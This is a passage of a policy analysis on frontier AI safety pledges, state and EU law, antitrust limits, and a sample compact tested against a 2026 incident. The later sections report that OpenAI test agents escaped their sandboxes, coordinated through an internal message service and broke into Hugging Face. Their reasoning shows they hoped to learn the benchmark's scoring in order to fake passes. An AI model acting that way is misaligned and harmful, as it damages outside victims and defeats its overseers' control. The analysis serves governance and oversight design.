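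### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI added a narrower exception to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. The reasoning is that a criminal would use the rival's model instead, so OpenAI's stricter safeguards would prevent little harm. To make an adjustment, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

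According to Fortune (2025), critics of the revised framework included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. OpenAI's conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

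Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, has a broader condition. The company's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This condition could excuse the company from adopting the measures even if no rival had released anything dangerous.

Some of Anthropic's commitments in version 3.4 depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

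| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that only Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
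| A close race with at least one careless competitor | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last situation is arguably the most dangerous, and a single careless competitor is enough to create it.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses also differ in what happens when a company knows little about its rivals. OpenAI's duties apply until it has evidence that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay applies only once it has evidence that it is alone or that its rivals have been careful. Suppose a company can get convincing evidence about its rivals in only 30 percent of cases. A clause like OpenAI's would keep the company's duties in force in at least 70 percent of cases, while one like Anthropic's would impose a delay in at most 30 percent. AI companies know little about one another's internal safeguards, so this difference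 could matter more than the exact wording of the exception.

### How two companies release each other

Two companies with clauses like OpenAI's can end up released from their duties even if both act in good faith. Suppose companies A and B both start with safeguards at 10 on a ten-point scale. Each may go below 10 if the other's safeguards appear weaker, but must stay one level above the other. Because neither can see all of the other's precautions, each underestimates them by two levels.

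| Step | Rival's true level | Rival's level as it appears | New level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A adjusts | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| B adjusts | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| A adjusts again | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| B adjusts again | 7 | 5 | 6 |

After four adjustments, A is at 7 and B at 6, and each sincerely believes it is the more careful company. Both started at 10, so neither would have moved if it had had accurate information. The decline continues as long as the companies underestimate each other by more than the margin they have to keep. Commercial pressure makes underestimates likely, because a company that wants to release a model has little reason to look hard for its rival's hidden safeguards.

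Clauses like Anthropic's can fail less visibly. If each company will delay only after strong evidence that the other is being careful, each may wait for the other to provide it first. The clauses are compatible with both companies keeping strict safeguards or with neither doing so.

A duty can reasonably depend on what rivals do. A minimum-participation clause works this way, and it can protect careful companies from having to slow down alone. But the compact's office can check whether that clause is met by counting the members, whereas each AI company now judges its rivals' safeguards for itself.

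### Amendment rules for a compact

An AI compact could let its members tighten their safety frameworks freely while making it harder to loosen them. The numbers below are only examples.

| | Stricter rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The company alone | The company and the compact's independent panel |
| Notice | None | 60 days |
| Models covered | All, from the day of the change | Only those whose training starts after the change |
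| Published reasons | A short note | Every duty removed, what replaces it, and the evidence |

A long notice period for every change would be a mistake. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in the 134 days from version 3.0 to version 3.4, and some of the changes tightened it. Version 3.2, for example, let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. A 60-day notice period would have delayed that change without benefiting anyone.

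Anthropic publishes its reasons for revisions and, for most of the smaller ones, a marked-up comparison with the previous text. Its May 2026 list of versions includes no such comparison for version 3.0, the most important revision. Because a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, a list of the old duties and their replacements would be more useful. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps a similar record for the company's safety goals. It preserves the original wording and target date of each goal that Anthropic has completed or substantially changed, so readers can see whether the company met a goal or just rewrote it.

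The panel should approve a looser rule if the company shows that the old one doesn't work, as with the sixfold margin, or that a cheaper safeguard works as well. The cost of compliance alone shouldn't be enough, because a rule that restrains a company will usually cost it something. The banking alliance shows the risk of letting members vote on looser rules themselves.

Some amendments are stricter in one respect and looser in another. In version 3.0, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, it has covered models that can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but for weapons that could do damage comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse. The new wording requires a more capable model but less potential damage. The panel should judge such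 changes clause by clause, and treat a change as looser if it could allow the release of any model that the old text would have stopped.

If looser rules apply only to later models, a company cannot loosen the limit for a model after seeing its score. But a serious mistake in the rules may need correcting sooner, for example if a required test turns out to be dangerous to run. The panel could then suspend that requirement within days and order a substitute test.

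Clauses that depend on rivals need an outsider to verify the trigger. An evaluator with confidential access to both companies could measure their safeguards in the same way, which would remove most of the error in the example. If the rival refuses access, the evaluator can still attack its public model to see how easily its safeguards fail, though this would not cover models the rival uses only internally. The company's original duties should remain in force until the evaluator reports. Any relief should cover only the safeguard in question and lapse after a fixed period, such as 90 days.

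The compact should also bar a company from citing a reduction that its rival made under the same kind of clause. In the example, each company could still have dropped to 9 by underestimating the other's original safeguards, but the reductions would have stopped there.

Strict amendment rules give companies less reason to promise more than the compact's minimum, because extra promises are hard to withdraw. The compact could let a company label an extra promise as experimental and withdraw it freely during its first year, as long as the public can see the label. A company that is refused permission to change or withdraw a promise could also leave the compact, which is another reason for its duties to outlast its membership.

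## Legal backing for voluntary promises

A company that leaves a compact is still subject to the law wherever it does business. The law can also make a company's unilateral promises enforceable.

| Legal route | What the company did wrong | Who can act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow one's own framework | Broke its published rules | Usually a public authority | The company writes the rules |
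| Deception law | Misled people about its conduct | Public authorities, sometimes customers | Vague promises are hard to disprove |
| Contract | Broke a term it had agreed with someone | The other party | The public is not a party |
| Securities law | Misled investors about something important to them | Investors and the SEC | Compensates investors, not accident victims |

### Deception, contract and investors

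Laws against deception have been used to enforce voluntary promises before. In the late 1990s, American websites began to post privacy policies that few laws required. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, treated breaking such a policy as deceiving customers. Facebook settled one of these cases in 2011, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the resulting order. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, so the penalties escalated, but the $5 billion penalty came eight years after the first settlement.

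Nike's case is closer to a safety pledge. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike in California over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that these statements were commercial speech, so consumer law could apply if they were false. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. California voters have since limited private suits of this kind to people who lost money or property, which leaves most enforcement to public prosecutors.

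A promise of only "appropriate" testing is so vague that a prosecutor would find it hard to prove false. A company also may not have deceived anyone if it sincerely promised to test, then changed its mind and announced the change.

A public pledge is usually not a contract, because nobody gave the company anything in return. The company can make the pledge contractual by writing it into an agreement with a customer, an insurer or a government. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which federal agencies would authorise AI developers that met security standards and could later revoke the authorisation. The scheme would bind only companies that want federal business, and strict conditions might deter some of them.

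Investors' claims became more important on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers in an offering can recover losses caused by an important false statement in the registration document, even if the mistake was innocent. Companies' usual legal protection for forecasts doesn't cover initial offerings. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If a false safety claim in the document caused the shares to fall 10 percent below the offering price, investors could seek up to about $8.1 billion. For statements made after the offering, investors would generally have to show that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless.

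Courts often reject claims based on vague statements. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by Hewlett-Packard investors over an ethics code that the chief executive had violated, because it considered the code aspirational. By contrast, after an explosion killed 29 Massey Energy miners in 2010, investors in the coal company alleged that it had misled them about its safety record and obtained a $265 million settlement. An AI company therefore takes on more legal risk by saying "we tested every model before release" than by saying "we are committed to safety".

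Investors must also have lost money to bring a claim. If a company skips a promised test, releases its model early and overtakes a rival, its share price may rise, and its shareholders then have no loss to claim for.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

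Estimates of how many companies this covers differ widely. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts it at five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses outside estimates of computing power from May 2026 and counts only OpenAI and xAI. Companies rarely publish their computing power figures, so the second count is probably too low. From 2027, a California state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, considering whether outsiders can check who is covered.

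A large frontier developer has five main duties:

1. Publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally.
2. Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.
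3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets.
4. Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
5. Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework, apart from reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

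The penalty clause adds the penalty that the pledges lacked. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a shorter report with each model, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them, so under this clause alone their duties are still norms rather than enforceable rules.

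SB 53 does more to punish hidden breaches than to prevent weak promises. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, it only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, so a framework doesn't have to be strict. A company may also loosen its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. If a model exceeds the company's limit, the company could therefore raise the limit, release the model and publish its justification a month later.

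A $1 million fine is less than 18 hours of revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large. In the earlier example, a company gains $2 billion by skipping a test, which is 2,000 times the fine. Most of the deterrence would have to come from embarrassment and the risk of further lawsuits.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Three of its four categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face and the breach of the Australian Medicare portal are not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI probably had to report them only if they fit the fourth category.

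SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer in California to break its published framework, so employees who report a breach can claim legal protection. The law's own protections, including an anonymous internal channel, cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees still have the state's general protection for people who report violations of the law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility for SB 53's protections.

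*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to CSIS, legislators in July 2025 added a duty to hire outside evaluators but removed it before the final vote.

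The fullest defence of the law's approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank. Singer and colleagues write that legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check what the companies say. Singer and colleagues concede that California still needs stronger evaluators, enough information about serious incidents and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. They expect early decisions, such as how detailed a framework must be, to shape the system for years.

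So far, California has relied much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. *From Principles to Rules*, by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), also recommended starting with broad requirements, since specific ones go out of date quickly. But it combined this with close oversight by regulators and third parties and an urgent effort to build up regulators' expertise, and SB 53 contains little of either.

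### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's safety and security promises deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled.

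Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights the public shares. No claim under SB 53 appears in news accounts of the suit. The older laws may be more useful because they let the state ask a court to change how OpenAI works and to take any profits from the alleged violations. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so only the deception claim tests whether a safety pledge has legal force.

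The penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of at least 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation by each defendant, the maximum would be at least $265,000. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant for every person who read a misleading statement, a million readers would bring the maximum to $5 billion. Courts have discretion over the amount, but counting by audience can produce large penalties. A California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation, and an appeals court reduced this to $302 million.

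A ruling against OpenAI could lead lawyers to advise companies to disclose nothing voluntarily, since partial disclosure could expose them to deception claims. A broader duty to report incidents would remove the option of staying silent about them.

Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over its assurances to users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit also names Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The suit mainly concerns harm to ChatGPT users, including children, so it is less relevant to pledges on catastrophic risk.

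### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are broadly worded, so the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out detailed ways to meet them. Companies choose whether to sign the Code. Those that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while the others have to show compliance another way.

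Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code. Meta declined, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and rejected those on transparency and copyright. The Act still binds both companies, which is the main difference from the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members could simply leave.

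Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with $20 billion in turnover could owe $600 million, which is 600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. Even if detection were certain, the maximum fine would exceed a $2 billion gain from skipping a test only if the company's turnover were above about $67 billion.

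The Code also requires outside evaluation, a requirement that California's legislators dropped. CSIS notes exceptions for a model similar to one already considered safe and for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. While evaluators are scarce, companies could use the second as an excuse to avoid evaluation.

The Commission has yet to show how it will use its powers. Reuters (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, said on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents escaped from test environments and entered other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Act is weakest before a model's release, when several of the worst incidents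 have happened.

### Other states and Congress

New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table uses CSIS's comparison, which runs to June 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
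|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but companies disclose whether they used it | Optional, on the same terms | Required | Required, with two exceptions |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate tier |

A newer California law, SB 813, creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. If someone later sues an audited company, the audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability. On 18 November, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom called for independent monitors inside AI companies, emergency shutdown orders and authority to "cap" AI that improves itself. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with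 the legislature on these recommendations from January, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

Federal law could override all of this. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration wants to replace those laws with a light national one. By contrast, the revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, outlined in November, would set a federal floor and add self-improving AI to the catastrophic risks it covers. Opponents have blocked a separate bill by Senator Mark Warner. Hashim and colleagues thought the prospects for federal legislation within a few months were grim, though the odds were "far from zero".

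Amodei's November proposal goes beyond any of the enacted laws. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the leading companies, and it would let the government block risky training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. With such a law, a careful company would not have to slow down alone.

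### When self-policing is more than symbolic

Evidence from environmental regulation suggests that a legal framework helps only if somebody inspects. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. From 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. They treated joining this scheme as a promise to self-police, and examined which plants then improved their compliance.

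Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep them if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement based on deterrence.

Regulators didn't assign plants to these conditions at random, so other differences may explain part of the results. For example, companies that promised only under threat may have been less willing from the start. The results are still discouraging for pledges about frontier AI, because no government inspects all the leading companies the way regulators inspected these plants. They also suggest that a compact would do least to change the companies with the worst records.

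In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed combining trust with force through a pyramid of enforcement. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If a company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Most cases should end near the base, because companies know the penalties will get harsher if they don't cooperate.

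Ayres and Braithwaite also described "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a regulator approves them, and breaking them is illegal. SB 53 follows this design but omits the approval. It also lacks a severe final penalty, because AI developers need no licence that California could revoke. The European Commission has a stronger penalty available, since it can restrict a model's access to the market. California's proposed shutdown orders would add a severe penalty, but a governor might hesitate to shut down a model that hospitals and banks rely on, so both California and the EU need credible intermediate penalties.

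### When rivals may agree on safety

Antitrust law can also stop companies from making safety promises together. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and successful private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a common safety standard against the harm to competition. But they condemn some agreements without weighing the benefits, including plain agreements to fix prices or limit output.

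| What AI companies might agree to do | Rough legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about dangerous failures | Low | They needn't share prices or launch dates |
| Use common tests, open to every developer | Low to moderate | Members could design tests that favour their own models |
| Ask cloud providers not to serve companies that fail | High | It resembles a boycott |
| Delay releases or limit research together | Highest | It restricts what customers can buy |

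Joint exclusion is an old risk. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had refused its burner a seal of approval after tests influenced by competitors, and that utilities then wouldn't supply gas to people who used it. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. An AI compact would be safer if it had published criteria, independent testers and a right of appeal, and if each customer decided for itself whether to buy from a company that failed the tests.

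A good motive would be a weak antitrust defence for AI companies that agreed to slow development. An engineers' society once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies could reply that they would be limiting a dangerous product rather than protecting their fees. But a judge would probably notice that a slowdown would also let them spend less on research while keeping their customers.

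Government encouragement doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known and approved of it, because Congress hadn't authorised it. President Trump's signature on the White House Accord would probably not protect a joint slowdown either.

### GARM

A lawsuit can end a voluntary body before any court rules, as happened with the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). The World Federation of Advertisers set up GARM in 2019 to help brands avoid advertising beside harmful content. GARM wrote common definitions of such content. In a July 2024 report, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accused GARM of coordinating boycotts. X, formerly Twitter, sued the federation and several advertisers on 6 August, alleging that they had conspired to withhold advertising after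 Elon Musk bought the company. The federation denied wrongdoing but announced two days later that it was closing GARM because the allegations had drained its resources.

GARM was a small nonprofit, and a body funded by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could afford better lawyers. But X also sued individual advertisers. A cloud provider or insurer that favors members of an AI compact over other companies might face similar claims, and might decide the compact isn't worth the trouble.

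### Exemptions and supervision

Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan before they start. In a favourable letter, the department states its present intentions, but a state or a rival can still sue. Under a 2004 law, a standards organisation that notifies the government of its work can limit its liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. The companies that help write the standards don't get the same protection.

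The Defense Production Act offers stronger legal protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, which the act defines broadly, and gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over what they do under those agreements. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. An agreement on AI safety tests might qualify, but the administration would have to be willing to sponsor it.

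States can also shield private conduct from federal antitrust law if they clearly state the policy behind the conduct and actively supervise it. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied this protection to North Carolina's dental board, whose members were mostly practising dentists, because the state wasn't supervising it. A California AI standards body run by the companies would face the same problem unless public officials reviewed its decisions and could veto them.

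For a slowdown, the simplest solution is for a public authority to set the limit itself, because companies that each obey a legal limit haven't made an agreement with one another. The compact could keep the lower-risk work, such as warnings and common tests.

### Do pledges prepare the way for law or delay it?

Supporters see self-regulation as a faster and more flexible way to govern a technology that changes quickly. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the White House Accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard, though it leaves some questions unanswered. Trump's adviser David Sacks objects more directly to the alternative, and called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that the leading companies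 would help write rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Critics reply that companies can't be relied on to restrain themselves. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Hashim and colleagues, called it "a terrible plan" to depend on persuading AI companies to pace themselves. Mitch and colleagues, who studied seven American security regimes, rated self-regulation low on both security and likely compliance, and government-enforced standards high on both. These ratings are judgements about security practices, and the researchers also rated self-regulation best at keeping companies' costs down.

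Voluntary pledges prepared the way for SB 53. Its opening section cites the companies' voluntary frameworks as an industry best practice and notes that some developers' reporting still falls short. AEI also regards mandatory transparency as the right starting point. But the pledges may also have limited what the law could demand. CSIS found that modest bills resembling industry practice passed, while the most demanding ones failed. Companies had promised outside audits only "as appropriate", and legislators dropped the audit requirement from the California and New York laws but kept it in Illinois. Nobody can tell what legislators would have passed if the companies had promised nothing.

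Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) tested the delaying effect in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using survey experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Hearing about even modest voluntary environmental programmes reduced all three groups' support for stricter laws, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The policies were hypothetical, so the effect on actual legislation may be smaller. Still, the result suggests that a compact joined by every leading AI company could delay a law more than one that a few prominent companies haven't joined.

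Delaying legislation isn't always harmful. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) uses a model to show that companies may restrain themselves just enough to avert a law, and that under some conditions everyone gains because nobody has to pay for a political fight. The argument is weaker for AI because many of the people an accident would hurt live in other countries and have no part in American politics.

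A compact's drafters can reduce the risk that it displaces legislation. They could require members to give legislators the compact's anonymised records of breaches and failed tests, which would show where voluntary rules aren't working. They could also forbid members to cite the compact as a reason to oppose a law that makes the compact's minimum rules compulsory. Members could still oppose stricter laws.

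## A sample set of rules tested on a real incident

Drafters can look for gaps in a compact by applying it to an incident that has already happened. The nine rules below illustrate this method and are not anyone's proposal. Each has all five parts of Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, including the "or else".

The rules assume that each member has left a $1 billion bond with a trustee. The compact's office collects reports and keeps a list of approved evaluators. A panel of three outsiders rules on breaches, and no member can loosen a rule without the panel's consent.

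| Rule and type | Who | Duty | When | Or else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop officer (position) | Each member | Must appoint a stop officer who can halt any run and doesn't answer to the team running it | Within 30 days of joining | Loses 1 percent of its bond each month until it does |
| Leaving (boundary) | A departing member | Must give 90 days' notice, and keep following the rules for models whose training began while it was a member | Whenever it leaves | Loses its whole bond |
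| Daily search (information) | Each member | Must search its agents' records for signs that they have left their assigned environment, and send these to the stop officer | Every day, in training as well as testing | Loses 1 percent for each week missed |
| Stopping (choice) | The stop officer | Must halt the run | If an agent reaches a system it wasn't given, unless staff show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | The member loses 5 percent |
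| Restarting (aggregation) | Each member | Must not restart the run until the stop officer and an outside evaluator both agree that the fault is fixed and live monitoring is on | After any halt | Loses 10 percent |
| Notice (information) | Each member | Must tell the system's owner, the owner's government and the compact's office | Within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting that its agent entered an outside system without permission | Loses 1 percent for each day late, up to 30 |
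| Break-ins (scope) | Each member | Must not let an agent enter an outside system without permission, whatever precautions it took | Always, including during tests | Loses 10 percent and pays the owner's costs |
| Investigation (choice) | Each member | Must open its records and staff to an investigator whom the office picks and who sets the scope | After any break-in | The panel assumes that missing evidence would have counted against the member |
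| Payment (payoff) | The trustee | Must halve the loss if the member identified itself first, take the whole bond if it hid the incident, and pay the money to the victim and then to safety research | After the panel rules | The panel replaces the trustee |

A member could halt every run on time and still lose part of its bond if an agent got into someone else's system. This rule is harsh, but only the member can decide how securely to confine its agents.

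OpenAI adopted the 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts after the incident (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Several other rules also respond to what went wrong in July 2026, so the fact that they fit this case fairly well is less informative than the points where they still fail.

### The test behind the break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, on its model GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it didn't intend to release. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

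METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an internal software service and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their written reasoning shows that they mostly hoped to learn how ExploitGym scored answers so that they could fake a pass. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were trying to fool, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores.

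Suppose that OpenAI had joined the sample compact at the start of 2026.

### From the first signs to the restart

On 26 May, agents in a research run used Hugging Face login credentials they had found online to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Around the same time, one of its teams noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The leaders who handled the problems in early July did not know how significant these messages were.

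Under the sample rules, a daily search should have found the logins by 27 May. The stop officer would have halted the run, and Hugging Face would have received a notice by 28 May, about six weeks before the main attack. Hugging Face could then have looked for other exposed credentials, which the agents relied on again in July.

On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving messages for one another and using the software service to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. Heavy agent activity continued for another week, until it took the service down late on 4 July.

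The stopping rule would have taken this decision away from the staff on call. They had confirmed that the activity was real, so the stop officer would have had to halt the run within half an hour.

OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, took the service offline and blocked the flaw that the agents had used. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The restarting rule would have required an outside evaluator to agree first. That requirement was probably the best remaining chance to prevent the attack, but the evaluator might well have agreed, because OpenAI had fixed the faults it knew about. The agents got back onto the internet a day later through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

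Live monitoring, the rule's other condition, would probably have helped more. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may overstate the benefit, because OpenAI made its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

### The break-in and the notice

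On 9 July, agents took control of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Over the next two days they ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about separate activity led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. It found on 20 July that they were connected to the attack, and it told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

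OpenAI would therefore have met the 24-hour deadline for the July break-in, at least with respect to Hugging Face. But by then, nine days had passed since the attack began. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes the monitoring systems that failed to alert the researchers running the test. The daily search is the only sample rule that addresses this delay. If the search had worked, OpenAI would have found the 8 July internet access on 9 July, two days before the agents reached Hugging Face.

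OpenAI did more than the sample rules would have required when it shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, although it found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. The stopping rule covers only the run that caused the alert, so other copies of a dangerous model could keep working. A better rule would cover those copies too, but a company can stop only the ones it knows about.

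### The case before the panel

Hugging Face would be the obvious complainant, so the dispute procedure would have to let the owner of a damaged system file a case. The table shows what OpenAI could lose before any reduction. The arguments are guesses at what OpenAI might say.

| Charge | Possible loss | What OpenAI could argue |
|---|---|---|
| It did not halt the run in late May | $50 million | One team noticed odd behaviour, but no alert reached the stop officer |
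| It did not tell Hugging Face about the May logins | Up to $300 million | The team saw internet access, not the use of Hugging Face accounts, so nobody had reason to suspect a break-in |
| It did not halt the run on 27 June | $50 million | As far as staff knew, the agents were still inside OpenAI's own network |
| It restarted on 7 July without an evaluator's agreement | $100 million | Very little, since the evaluator either agreed or didn't |
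| Its agents broke into Hugging Face | $100 million, plus Hugging Face's costs | Hugging Face has overstated its costs |

The argument about 27 June is weak because the stopping rule covers any system that an agent wasn't given, including OpenAI's own. The argument about the May logins is much stronger, and the panel would need internal messages to judge it. Without that charge, the total is $300 million, which the trustee would halve to $150 million because OpenAI identified itself before Hugging Face had publicly named an attacker.

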